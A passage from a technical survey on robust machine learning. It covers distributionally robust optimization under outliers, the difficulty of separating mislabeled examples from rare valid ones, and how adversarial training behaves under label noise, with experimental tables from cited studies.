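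In an experiment that varied the strength of the score, the new method with λ = 8 had a lower excess risk than standard Wasserstein DRO only when it used the score. Standard Wasserstein DRO had an excess risk of 3.0. The new method had 4.9 with the unbalanced distance alone and no score, 1.3 with a score equal to the distance, and 0.06 with a score of twice the distance.

The next table compares the methods on regression with 10% outliers. Each cell shows the excess risk, with the running time in seconds in parentheses.

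| Training examples | Standard Wasserstein DRO | Removal before measuring | Unbalanced transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.230 (0.1) | 0.103 (0.4) | 0.060 (2.7) |
| 2,000 | 0.441 (3.3) | 0.050 (29.8) | 0.038 (4.7) |
| 10,000 | 0.352 (28.9) | 0.033 (1,438.7) | 0.033 (11.9) |
| 20,000 | 0.380 (110.8) | (over 12,000) | 0.031 (22.2) |

Both robust methods remove most of the damage. Unbalanced transport is more accurate on small samples. At 10,000 examples the two are equally accurate, but unbalanced transport is faster because it trains on one example at a time, whereas the convex program gains constraints with every example.

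These regression runs provide little evidence about protection against moved points. Wang and colleagues show that when λ is large enough compared with the score and the model's coefficients, the adversary gains nothing by moving any point. Their settings meet this condition for all models with moderate coefficients, so for those models the objective is just ERM with exponential weights.

In classification, accuracy depended heavily on the size of the outliers. The experimenters used 100 examples, multiplied 10% of the inputs by −C, and kept the labels. The table shows accuracy in percent.

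| C | Standard Wasserstein DRO | Removal before measuring | Unbalanced transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73 | 72 | 92 |
| 10 | 66 | 79 | 93 |
| 30 | 68 | 90 | 96 |
| 100 | 56 | 97 | 95 |

Wang and colleagues explain that the CVaR step filters out only outliers that lie far from the regular data. Their own method can also perform badly with the wrong settings. At C = 10, it stayed above 90% over a wide range of λ and β but fell to 47% when both were very large. A large λβ flattens the exponential weights, so the score has little effect.

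Every outlier in these tests was far from the center, where a distance-based score can detect it. An ordinary photograph with the wrong label would get a low score. The theory doesn't cover this case, because it proves that the optimizer converges but doesn't bound the error that outliers cause.

### Cleaning for the past and a penalty for the future

Li and colleagues put the ball around the clean distribution P instead of around the data:

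min over θ of max over Q with W(P, Q) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ℓ(θ, Z)].

The learner must solve this problem without access to P, using only a sample corrupted under the adaptive model from the first section.

The penalty formula from the sensor example makes this possible. Suppose the loss depends on the inputs only through a linear prediction θ·x, is convex in that prediction, and changes by at most ζ per unit of prediction. Logistic, hinge, absolute and Huber losses all qualify. For the first three, and for regression and classification losses of this kind in general, the problem is equivalent to

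min over θ of E_P[ℓ(θ, Z)] + ρζ‖θ‖,

with a norm that depends on how the adversary measures distance. The penalty handles the later shift and doesn't involve the data at all. Only the average loss does, so the rest is a standard problem in robust statistics.

The average loss affects training through its gradient, which is an average of vectors βᵢxᵢ. Here βᵢ is the slope of example i's loss with respect to the prediction, and its size is at most ζ. The algorithm estimates this average with a "robust-mean oracle", a subroutine that returns an approximate mean of the clean vectors. The oracle works like the filter described in the previous section, except that it lowers the weight of suspicious vectors instead of removing them.

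The filter requires clean vectors with bounded variance. Li and colleagues assume that the inputs have a variance of at most σ² in every direction and prove that multiplying them by bounded slopes preserves the property the filter requires. A fraction ε of the vectors can then shift the mean by only about σζ√ε without inflating the variance enough for the filter to catch them. This argument also covers wrong labels on ordinary inputs, which the algorithm doesn't have to detect because their bounded slopes limit the harm they can do.

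In each round of training, the algorithm updates the model using the robust mean, then updates the slopes using the raw data, including outliers. An outlier can corrupt only its own slope, and the filter limits the effect in the next round. The proof shows that the algorithm produces the same sequence of models as an ideal version that runs on clean data with a slightly inaccurate mean.

The final model's worst-case loss is within a constant times

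σζ√ε · ‖θ*‖

of the best possible, where θ* is the best model. Reducing this error by half requires a quarter of the contamination. The error doesn't grow with the dimension, and the method needs a sample of about d/ε examples, ignoring logarithms and constants. With 100 inputs and 1% contamination, that is on the order of 10,000 examples.

These are theorems without experiments. They apply to a narrow class of models and do not cover neural networks, squared error or the order-2 distance. They also assume that every example the adversary does not alter is accurate, whereas Nietert and colleagues allow small errors in all of these examples.

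### Two sanity checks

Li and colleagues propose two tests for any method meant to handle both problems. It should reduce to ordinary outlier-robust learning when there is no later shift, and to ordinary DRO when there are no outliers. Their own method passes both, because the penalty vanishes at ρ = 0 and the filter has nothing to correct at ε = 0. They argue that many earlier methods fail at least one of these tests.

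Li and colleagues mainly criticize the set that Nietert and colleagues use. With ρ = 0 and no limit on σ, its computable version becomes CVaR at level 1−ε, which keeps the examples with the highest losses. The original version, which allows replacement, adds ε times the largest possible loss, which is infinite for many loss functions. Li and colleagues conclude that the method is better suited to outliers in the test data than in the training data.

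The first of these limits is less alarming than the name CVaR suggests. In the earlier example of 1,000 points, CVaR at level 0.98 would drop 20 ordinary points and raise the mislabeled points' share of the weight from 2% to 2.04%, which offers no protection but is hardly worse than ERM.

More importantly, both limits drop the class G. Li and colleagues describe the moment bounds as an aid to computation and not part of the original definition, but the 2023 paper includes G in its definition from the start and calls such assumptions necessary for meaningful guarantees. With G and ρ = 0, its theorem still bounds the harm from training outliers by about L√(dε). Removing G removes the assumption about clean data that any such method needs. The 2025 guarantee also relies on a variance bound.

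Restoring G weakens two further objections. The first is that the set can't handle estimating a mean with squared error, the simplest task in robust statistics, because the worst case under the order-1 distance is infinite. A limit on the mean squared distance from the center makes it finite. The second is that the risk bound grows with the dimension of the data or of the features the loss depends on, but that feature dimension is only 1 or 2 for a linear model with one output. The slow sampling rate remains a disadvantage, and the efficient algorithm for low-dimensional features only covers an adversary that adds bad examples, not one that also deletes good ones.

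Unbalanced transport has more complicated limits. They follow from its closed form:

| Method | No later shift | No outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Removal before measuring, with G | Worst case over distributions in G | Wasserstein DRO within G |
| Removal before measuring, without G | CVaR at level 1−ε, or infinite | Wasserstein DRO |
| Unbalanced transport | ERM if β stays fixed; a tilted loss if λβ does | Wasserstein DRO if h = 0 and β grows without limit |
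| Filter plus penalty | Outlier-robust learning | Wasserstein DRO |

Making λ very large stops the adversary from moving points. If β stays fixed, λβ grows too, the weights become equal, and the method becomes ERM on the corrupted data. If λβ stays fixed, the weights stay unequal, but whether they protect against outliers depends entirely on the score.

Li and colleagues also show how DORO can fail without any shift. Suppose the clean data are standard normal in 10,000 dimensions, so nearly every point lies about 100 units from the origin. An adversary places 1% of the data 100 units along the first axis, which moves the contaminated mean to 1 unit along that axis. The squared distance from this mean is 9,801 for an outlier and about 10,001 for a typical clean point, so dropping the highest 1% of losses removes only clean points. The filter would easily detect the outliers, because the variance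 along the first axis is about 100 instead of 1.

### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Some newer methods use similar mathematics for a different problem. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, assume clean training data and prepare for outliers at test time. (A credal set is a set of plausible distributions.) Their adversary replaces a fraction ε of the clean distribution with anything inside a "bulk" region, which the method learns from the data so that it contains most of the probability. The objective is

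(1−ε) · average loss + ε · largest loss in the bulk.

Restricting the adversary to the bulk keeps the second term finite, and a separate bound covers what lies outside the bulk. Chen and colleagues also explain the form of the limits above. An adversary that adds bad data produces an average plus a maximum, and one that deletes low-loss data produces CVaR. Total variation allows both adding and deleting.

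*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* covers corrupted training data. Its ambiguity set contains the distributions with a limited second moment under which every available decision's expected loss is at most ρ above its estimated loss. Because the ρ bound restricts only increases in the decisions' losses, ρ can shrink at a rate of about 1/√n in any dimension, provided that the estimate of each decision's loss is reliable. When the data are corrupted, protection against outliers has to come from the way these losses are estimated.

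*Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* also addresses corrupted training data, in a setting where several organizations train one model without sharing their records. The method combines the unbalanced distance and score with an adversary that also chooses how much weight each organization gets. On synthetic data with 5% to 10% outliers at each of three organizations, its accuracy was 95.4%, compared with 77.1% for the best of three robust methods without outlier handling.

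The gain over ERM was much smaller on real census data, at 84.6% compared with 83.1% for predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The score targeted people with capital gains above about $20,000 but a recorded income of $50,000 or less. The method treats these records as likely outliers because they break the usual pattern, but correct records of unusual people would also break it.

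## Can an algorithm tell a bad example from a rare one?

Trimming works when wrong labels have higher losses than valid examples. But a rare group can be the same size and have the same losses as a cluster of wrong labels, in which case any rule that uses only losses must treat the two alike. This is the main objection to trimming, and two small data sets are enough to prove it.

### Two data sets with identical losses

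Suppose a model classifies photographs as waterbirds or landbirds from two numbers. One describes the bird (+1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and the other the background (+1 for water, −1 for land). Data sets A and B contain the same 1,000 rows:

| Rows | First number | Second number | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 475 | +1 | +1 | waterbird |
| 475 | −1 | −1 | landbird |
| 25 | −1 | +1 | waterbird |
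| 25 | +1 | −1 | landbird |

In A, the first number describes the background and the second describes the bird, so the last 50 rows are correctly labeled birds in unusual places. In B, the first number describes the bird and the second describes the background, so the same 50 rows are labeling errors, such as landbirds shown in front of water and labeled as waterbirds.

The model receives only the numbers and labels, so for any given parameters, each row has the same loss in A as in B. Any rule that computes weights from losses therefore gives the 50 rows the same weight in both. In A they should get extra weight, because they are the only evidence that the label depends on the bird rather than the background. In B the modeler should drop or relabel them, because they teach the model to rely on the background. Early in the training of a linear classifier, these rows have the highest losses.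 CVaR at α = 0.05 then puts all its weight on them, which is right for A but harmful in B. DORO with ε = 0.05 drops them, which is right for B but removes the rare birds from A.

The two data sets have the same losses, gradients and distances between rows, so no calculation on the training data alone can separate A from B. One row with the numbers −1 and +1 and a checked label would be enough to tell them apart.

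### An open question from 2018

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues studied services that lose the users they serve badly. As users from a group leave, the group's share of the training data shrinks, and the next model serves it even worse. They used χ²-DRO to break this cycle without knowing the groups, and tested it on paid workers who retyped tweets with an autocomplete system. In a simulation based on the workers' answers, DRO raised median satisfaction for tweets in African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and the retention rate from 0.70 to 0.85.

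They also warned that an adversary's high-loss points can easily resemble a minority group. They left open whether an algorithm can be "both fair to unknown latent groups and robust" to outliers.

An algorithm can't tell a bad example from a rare one without further assumptions, as A and B show. To separate the two, Zhai and colleagues' DORO assumes that outliers have the highest losses, and Kim and colleagues make much the same assumption. Other methods assume that outliers are isolated, that errors are random enough for an example's neighbors to outvote them, or that someone has checked part of the data.

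### Upweighting a first model's errors

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Evan Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, does not account for wrong labels. It trains an ordinary model, collects the training examples that this model gets wrong, and trains a second model with those examples repeated many times. If the first model relies on a shortcut such as the background, its errors should come mostly from rare groups.

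Label noise can make the second stage repeat mostly mislabeled images. In Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto backgrounds, 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on the less usual background for its type. Suppose the first model judges only by background. With correct labels, its errors are exactly those 240 images. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels changes its errors to about 192 rare images with correct labels and 911 common images with wrong ones, so about 83% of the errors are mislabeled images. If the second stage repeats each error more than four times, wrong labels outnumber correct ones among the common images.

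In experiments, accuracy falls as sharply as this arithmetic suggests. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* that JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 84.6% without added noise, 56.5% with 10% of the labels flipped, 6.0% with 20% and 2.7% with 30%. On CelebA it falls from 82.2% to 15.1% over the same range.

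Newer methods save time by retraining only a network's last layer on the error set, but many have the same weakness. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) tested two, SELF and RAD, in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*. SELF keeps only the errors with the highest losses, and on Waterbirds it fell from 92.8% to 7.6% at 10% label noise. RAD, which upweights all the errors of a heavily regularized first model, fell from 91.2% to 79.3%. On colored handwritten digits, an easier task, both lost less than five points even at 30% noise.

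A first model that resists label noise doesn't solve this. As Stromberg and colleagues point out, such a model predicts the true class for mislabeled examples, so they count as errors and enter the error set. END, a 2022 method by Oh and colleagues, instead selects examples by how uncertain the first model is about them. Its accuracy hardly drops as noise rises, but on clean Waterbirds data it is about eight points below the best methods.

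### Similar gradients and similar inputs

Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, object that a minority group can easily have higher losses than the outliers, in which case DORO discards the minority. Their method, GRASP, groups examples by the change each one would make to the model. In logistic regression, the gradient for an example with input x and label y (0 or 1) is

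(p − y) · (x, 1),

where p is the predicted probability of label 1. Well-fitted examples have gradients near zero, wherever their inputs lie. Badly fitted examples keep roughly their original positions, up to a sign, so a rare group should form a dense cluster, while a random error should lie alone. GRASP runs a clustering algorithm within each class, deletes the isolated points, and passes the clusters to group DRO as if they were known groups.

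The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. Only the last column used true group labels, in training or in validation.

| Data set | ERM | DORO | GRASP | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 5% of labels flipped | 53.3 | 60.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Waterbirds, no added outliers | 60.8 | 58.9 | 68.5 | 86.7 |
| COMPAS | 47.1 | 47.1 | 47.4 | 46.3 |
| CivilComments | 46.6 | 49.1 | 68.0 | 69.4 |

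GRASP's result on CivilComments is impressive for a method that needs no group labels. The evidence on added noise is much weaker. Every worst-group figure on the synthetic data is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests that the worst group had about 15 test examples, so GRASP's lead over DORO may be three test examples. Zeng and colleagues also contaminated Waterbirds by flipping 2% of the labels and distorting 3% of the images. But GRASP's published accuracies on contaminated Waterbirds exactly match its CivilComments figures, which looks like a copying error.

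GRASP also depends on errors being scattered. In data set B, each set of 25 wrong rows forms a perfect cluster, so GRASP would protect it as a group. An annotator who keeps making the same mistake on similar photographs could produce such a cluster.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Geometry-Calibrated DRO*, build similarity between inputs into the objective. Their analysis identifies excessive focus on noisy examples as a probable root cause of DRO's over-pessimism, and they add calibration terms that depend on the geometry of the data. An ordinary divergence ignores whether a high-loss point has similar points around it. If the adversary can shift weight only between similar examples, it has trouble concentrating weight on an isolated one, though a dense cluster of wrong values would still be a problem. The new objective corresponds to the Helmholtz free energy in physics, whose entropy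 term favors spreading the weight out. Liu and colleagues report better results than conventional DRO, but they designed the method for regression, so there is no worst-group accuracy to compare with the figures above.

### Letting the neighbors vote

Stromberg and colleagues correct the labels before they look for errors. Their method, kNN-RAD, finds each example's k nearest neighbors in a trained network's internal representation and replaces the example's label with the majority label among those neighbors. RAD then retrains the last layer.

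If the neighbors all belong to one class and 30% of labels are wrong at random, a vote among 11 neighbors gives the wrong answer about 8% of the time. Adding neighbors makes the vote more reliable, but once they include points from the other class, they can outvote a small cluster of correct labels. Stromberg and colleagues had to use fewer neighbors for the colored digits, whose classes split into several clusters.

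With 30% of the labels flipped, kNN-RAD had a worst-group accuracy of 79.5% on CelebA and 78.6% on CivilComments, compared with 0% and 54.4% for plain RAD. However, the networks in these tests had learned their representations from clean labels, and only the data for retraining the last layer was noisy. Someone whose whole training set is noisy may not have such a network.

### Known groups

Grouping limits the influence of evenly spread wrong labels only if mislabeled examples stay in their own group. In Waterbirds, the groups combine bird type and background. If the modeler assigns groups by the recorded label, flipping 10% of the labels moves about 350 landbirds on land into the group "waterbird on land", which has only 50 correctly labeled members left. Group DRO would then guard against high loss on a group in which 87% of the examples are mislabeled.

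Jo and colleagues found that Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.6% to 72.9% at 10% noise. Stromberg and colleagues found that with fixed weights based on group size, it fell only from 91.6% to 84.8% at 30% noise, but their tests used correct background annotations and a network trained on clean labels.

Group annotations can also be wrong. In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024), Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues found that RAD, which uses no group annotations in training, beat leading annotation-based methods on several data sets when only 5% of the annotations were wrong.

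### A small trusted set

Checked labels are the kind of information that could separate A from B. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, use a set with known groups to adjust the weights of other examples. They freeze everything in a trained network except the last layer and estimate how a little more weight on example i would change the loss on a trusted group:

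−(∇L)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

Here ∇L is the gradient of the trusted group's loss, ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the example's loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. If the result is positive, the example harms the group and loses weight. A checked copy of one of the 50 disputed rows would give that row a negative value in A and a positive one in B, because the correct label differs between the two. On average, the method's worst-group accuracy was one percentage point higher than that of the best earlier method with the same number of group labels. That comparison used standard benchmarks, so it doesn't measure resistance to wrong labels.

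Jo and colleagues tested for wrong labels. Their method, POTER, builds a reference set from validation examples with checked labels and known groups. For each class, it finds the way to move the training examples' weight onto the reference examples that minimizes the average distance moved, using distances from a pretrained network. Each training example gets a number fᵢ, which measures how much this minimum would rise if that example had more weight. Training then weights each example in proportion to exp(−fᵢ/τ). A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" lies far from the checked waterbirds, so it gets little weight whatever its loss.

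Weighting images only by their distance to the nearest reference images gave a worst-group accuracy of 76.7% on clean Waterbirds data, compared with 90.9% for POTER. Many common images can lie near the same few reference images, and optimal transport makes them share the limited weight available there.

The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) on Waterbirds as the share of randomly flipped labels rises. The first row for kNN-RAD comes from Stromberg and colleagues, and the other rows come from Jo and colleagues.

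| Method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| END | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 |
| kNN-RAD, network trained on clean labels | 90.9 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 86.9 |
| kNN-RAD, network trained on noisy labels | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |

POTER's advantage depends on the data set. On CivilComments with 30% noise, it scored 63.1%, about the same as kNN-RAD (62.9%) and AFR (63.3%), a method that upweights high-loss examples. Jo and colleagues explain that tuning on validation data pushed AFR toward nearly equal weights, which mostly removed the upweighting.

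The trusted set is also larger than it sounds. For clean Waterbirds data it held 599 images from the rare groups, more than twice as many as the training set did. Using a random tenth of them still gave 89.8%, although model selection still used the validation set. Jo and colleagues also matched the reference to the kind of noise, balancing common and rare groups for flips throughout the data and using only rare groups for flips within those groups. A user who doesn't know where the errors are wouldn't know which reference to choose.

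### When the noise sits in one group

Neighbor voting relies on label errors being spread out. To test what happens when they are not, Jo and colleagues flipped labels only in the rare groups, which are the two unusual bird–background combinations in Waterbirds and blond men in CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for each share of wrong labels within those groups.

| Data set and method | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
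|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, kNN-RAD | 88.1 | 77.5 | 72.6 | 52.9 | 17.9 | 7.5 |
| Waterbirds, POTER | 90.0 | 89.0 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 82.4 | 78.3 |
| CelebA, kNN-RAD | 79.4 | 76.9 | 73.3 | 70.4 | 73.0 | 63.7 |
| CelebA, POTER | 90.6 | 88.0 | 87.6 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 84.8 |

At the highest rate, only about 144 of the 4,795 Waterbirds labels (3%) are wrong. Someone auditing the whole data set would probably consider it clean. Yet kNN-RAD does far worse here than with 30% of all labels flipped at random. Once most labels in a group are wrong, a vote among its members keeps the wrong labels and flips the correct ones.

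POTER still works because its reference labels came from outside the corrupted data. If the same careless annotator had labeled both sets, the reference set would contain the same errors. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the reference labels at random, about 60% of the reference examples labeled as waterbirds were actually landbirds, yet worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell only to 82.5%. But they added no noise to the training labels in that test. They write that protecting a group missing from the reference set remains an open challenge.

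## How does adversarial training respond to wrong or doubtful labels?

Wrong labels can harm both divergence-based DRO and adversarial training, but in different ways, because the DRO adversary changes an example's weight and the adversary in adversarial training changes its input. In some experiments, wrong labels harm adversarial training less than ERM.

### More pull for borderline points

The difference is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier. With labels y of +1 and −1 and a score of w·x, an example's margin is m = y(w·x), which is positive when the classifier is right. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its gradient is

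−(1/(1 + e^m)) · yx.

The fraction is the gradient factor. It lies between 0 and 1 and determines how hard the example pulls on w.

Against a linear classifier, an adversary that may change each input feature by up to r does the most damage by changing every feature by r in the harmful direction. This lowers the margin by r‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) uses the general form of this result. The reduction is the same for every example, whether its label is right or wrong.

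The table shows the gradient factors for three examples when r‖w‖₁ = 1. For comparison, the last column gives the ERM factor multiplied by the relative weight a KL adversary would give the example.

| Example | Clean margin | ERM | Adversarial training | KL reweighting, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 0.006 |
| Borderline | 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.622 | 0.077 |
| Mislabeled | −3 | 0.953 | 0.982 | 2.538 |

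The attack adds the most pull to the borderline example. The mislabeled example already had nearly full pull under ERM, and its factor can't exceed 1, so its share of the total falls from 69% to 57%. Reweighting instead raises that share to 97%.

The same thing happens in the earlier example of 1,000 points if the model is logistic and the attack lowers every margin by 1. The mislabeled points' share of the pull falls from about 9% under ERM to about 5%, whereas CVaR raised it to 46%. The rare group's share also falls, from 17% to 11%, because the attack turns many of the 930 ordinary points into borderline cases, so adversarial training doesn't help this neglected group.

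This dilution depends on the logistic gradient being bounded. With the exponential loss, which Chen, Cao and Gu analyze, the attack multiplies every example's factor by the same number, so the shares don't change.

The attack also changes the direction in which each example pulls the weights, from yx to yx − r·sign(w), which adds a push toward zero. A mislabeled example exerts this push at nearly full strength. To raise the loss on a landbird labeled "waterbird", the adversary makes the image look even more like a landbird to the model, and training then penalizes the model for classifying it as a landbird.

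### Fitting a wrong label over a whole neighborhood

Unlike a linear model, a large network can bend its decision boundary around a single mislabeled point. Under ERM, it only has to predict the wrong label at the point itself, so the region of wrong predictions can be tiny. Under adversarial training, that region has to include everything within distance r of the point.

A larger island is harder to form but does more damage if it forms. If a correctly labeled example of the true class lies within 2r of the mislabeled one, their neighborhoods overlap, and no classifier can satisfy both labels in the overlap. If the network does form the island, it misclassifies unaltered test images within r of the mislabeled example, and an attacker can push any image within 2r into the island. With the tiny island that ERM needs, an attacker can do this only to images within r.

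Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved that even tiny islands can ruin robustness if there are enough of them. Suppose K small regions together hold a share c of the data distribution. Each has a single true class, a probability of at least c′/K and a size that lets an attacker move between any two of its points. Training labels are flipped independently with probability ε. If the number of training examples n is at least

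(K / (εc′)) · log(K/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial error of at least c.

With that many examples, every region probably contains at least one with a flipped label, and an attacker can move any test point in the region onto that example. If 100 equally likely regions cover all the data and 1% of the labels are flipped, about 76,000 examples are enough for 95% confidence that every region contains a flipped label. Every test point is then open to attack, although the model's ordinary test error may be close to zero.

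Sanyal and colleagues illustrated this with a toy problem built from two MNIST images, a zero and a one. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to one image or the other, flipped some labels and trained a network by ERM. When the added noise was small, the examples were too alike for the network to memorize the flipped labels, and both ordinary and adversarial error stayed low. With more noise, the network fitted every label. At the highest noise setting, test error stayed near zero over a range of flip rates while adversarial error rose sharply.

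Most successful attacks ended up near mislabeled training points of the opposite class, as measured in the network's internal representation. Far fewer attacks succeeded early in training, when the network had learned the correct labels but not yet the flipped ones. On the full MNIST data, adversarial error again rose much faster than ordinary error as the share of random labels increased.

### How many wrong labels does adversarial training leave unfitted?

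Sanyal and colleagues also gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. ERM fitted every label, but adversarial training left 997 training examples misclassified, 994 of which had random labels.

The network still fitted most of the label noise, although this result is often taken as evidence that adversarial training ignores it. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so about 9,000 received random labels, and at least 8,000 of those labels would have been wrong. The network left only about one in eight of them unfitted. A misclassified training example was almost certainly one of the relabeled ones, but looking for misclassified examples would have missed most of the wrong labels.

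They found the same pattern in real labeling errors in MNIST and CIFAR-10, which ERM fitted and adversarial training did not. However, they found these errors by inspecting the examples that the adversarially trained models got wrong, so they would have missed any labeling errors those models had fitted.

Adversarial training also left rare but valid examples unfitted. Sanyal and colleagues measured rarity by self-influence, which is roughly how much less likely a model is to classify an example correctly when trained without it. On CIFAR-10, the training images that only the adversarially trained model got wrong had higher self-influence than average. Some closely resembled test images that this model also got wrong and ERM got right. DORO has the same problem of treating rare examples like bad ones, but there it comes from a designed trimming rule, which adversarial training lacks. This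 problem may explain part of the accuracy that adversarial training loses on unaltered images. In one set of networks, that accuracy fell from 95.3% under ERM to 81.6% at the largest perturbation budget.

### When fitting wrong labels does little harm

The theorem requires enough data to put a flipped label near almost every test point. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumption about single-class regions and proved a similar result for any distribution on a bounded region. They calculated that the general bound requires around 10⁷⁸⁴ examples on MNIST with changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, yet the effect appears with 50,000.

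A better proof can't close this gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal showed that, for points spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, some classifier can fit 1.01^d noisy labels and still resist nearly all small attacks, because the training points are so far apart. In practice, the damage must come largely from how networks fit wrong labels, or from structure in real images. Paleka and Sanyal suspect that networks form islands that are much wider than necessary in directions with no data.

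Chen, Cao and Gu studied adversarial training of linear classifiers on two noisy clusters in a space with many more dimensions than examples. They showed that if only a small share of the labels are wrong, the attack is moderate and the clusters are far enough apart, the trained classifier fits all the wrong labels and still comes close to the lowest possible error, both with and without an attack. This is consistent with Sanyal's theorem, which applies when the data are dense enough for mislabeled examples to have close neighbors.

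The effect of wrong labels also depends on the kind of error. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks by ERM on CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, about 9% of which were wrong even after a majority vote. These networks were almost as robust as those trained on the original labels, and clearly more robust than those trained with the same share of random flips. The human errors fell mostly on unusual images, which have few test images near them. Experiments with random flips may therefore exaggerate the harm from ordinary annotation errors.

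### Training on deliberately flipped labels

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison with ERM in *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*. They flipped 10% to 40% of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and MNIST, then trained the same networks with ERM and with adversarial training for 100 epochs. By the end, ERM fitted wrong labels as well as correct ones, and its test accuracy had risen and then dropped. Adversarial training fitted the wrong labels much less often, and its accuracy on unaltered test images dropped little or not at all late in training. On MNIST it did about as well as with correct labels, but on CIFAR-10 the flipped labels still lowered its accuracy somewhat.

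Zhu and colleagues explain this as smoothing. A mislabeled point usually has more correctly labeled neighbors than mislabeled ones, and the altered versions of those neighbors fill the space around it with correct labels. They demonstrated this with 23 points on a plane, two of them mislabeled. ERM formed an island of the wrong class around each mislabeled point. As they strengthened the training attack from one step to four, the islands shrank and then disappeared.

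The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also reports that adversarial training makes networks robust to label noise. Longer training gives a less favorable result. In *Nrat*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with uniformly flipped labels. The table gives robust accuracy (%) on correctly labeled test images at the best and last epochs. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that combines the loss on unaltered inputs with a penalty for predictions that change under attack.

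| Method | Correct labels | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 51.8 / 44.3 | 49.9 / 32.2 | 48.0 / 29.8 |
| TRADES | 60.0 / 55.6 | 56.7 / 39.7 | 54.8 / 26.1 |
| NRAT | 57.0 / 47.9 | 57.0 / 50.0 | 56.5 / 48.9 |

Flipping 40% of the labels lowered the robust accuracy of ordinary adversarial training by only four points at the best epoch, but by more than 14 points at the last epoch. Accuracy on unaltered images also fell late in training, from 77.3% to 69.2% with 40% of the labels flipped, but hardly changed with correct labels. Adversarial training therefore seems to delay the fitting of wrong labels more than prevent it. The two studies used different training schedules, so training time may not be the only reason their results differ.

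The best-epoch figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the epoch with the highest test accuracy, which a user with only noisy data couldn't identify. Chen, Wang and colleagues also lowered the initial learning rate for some noise levels to prevent training from collapsing.

Flipping labels only between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, did less damage late in training than flipping them uniformly. At a 40% flip rate, adversarial training ended at 38.3% accuracy, compared with 29.8% under uniform flips. Under ERM, by contrast, flips between similar classes are usually harder to handle than uniform ones.

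Their own method, NRAT, modifies TRADES by replacing the cross-entropy loss with one that is symmetric, meaning that its sum over all K possible labels for an input is a constant C. If an example has a loss of ℓ under its true label, its expected loss under uniform flips at rate ε is

(1 − εK/(K − 1)) · ℓ + εC/(K − 1).

With ten classes and 40% of the labels flipped, this noisy-label loss is 0.56 times the clean loss plus a constant, so the same classifier minimizes both. The guarantee is weaker for flips between similar classes, because it then requires a classifier with almost no loss, which no known classifier achieves under attack on CIFAR-10. NRAT lost much less accuracy late in training on flipped labels, but with correct labels it did worse than TRADES, by three points at the best epoch and eight at the last. *rSDNet* (2026) also looks for one loss that handles both wrong labels and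 attacks.

*Combining adversaries with antiadversaries in training* suggests lowering the loss of suspected mislabeled examples by altering their inputs. In the logistic example, this would only reduce the mislabeled point's gradient factor from 0.953 to 0.881. Lowering the point's weight would reduce its influence more effectively, at least in a linear model.

### Clean labels that become doubtful

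Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that adversarial training creates label noise even when every original label is right. They treat the true label of an image as a set of probabilities. For example, an ambiguous image might be a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3. An attack that lowers the model's probability for "cat" may also make the image a less clear example of a cat. But the altered image keeps the original's label, so the labels no longer match the true probabilities.

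For an ideal classifier that knows these probabilities, and a one-step attack, they prove that the share of label noise is at least

(r/2)(1 − q)A − (r²/4)B,

minus a sampling error that shrinks as the data set grows. Here q is the average true probability of the assigned labels, and A and B are positive constants that describe how the true probabilities vary around the training images. The bound is positive only if some of the original images are ambiguous, since the first term vanishes at q = 1. It grows with r at first, but the second term eventually overtakes the first, so the theorem doesn't prove that a stronger attack always creates more noise.

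Their version for real networks relies on an adversarially trained network having learned approximately the true probabilities. The error term in that approximation is too large to be informative unless many training images are close together relative to r.

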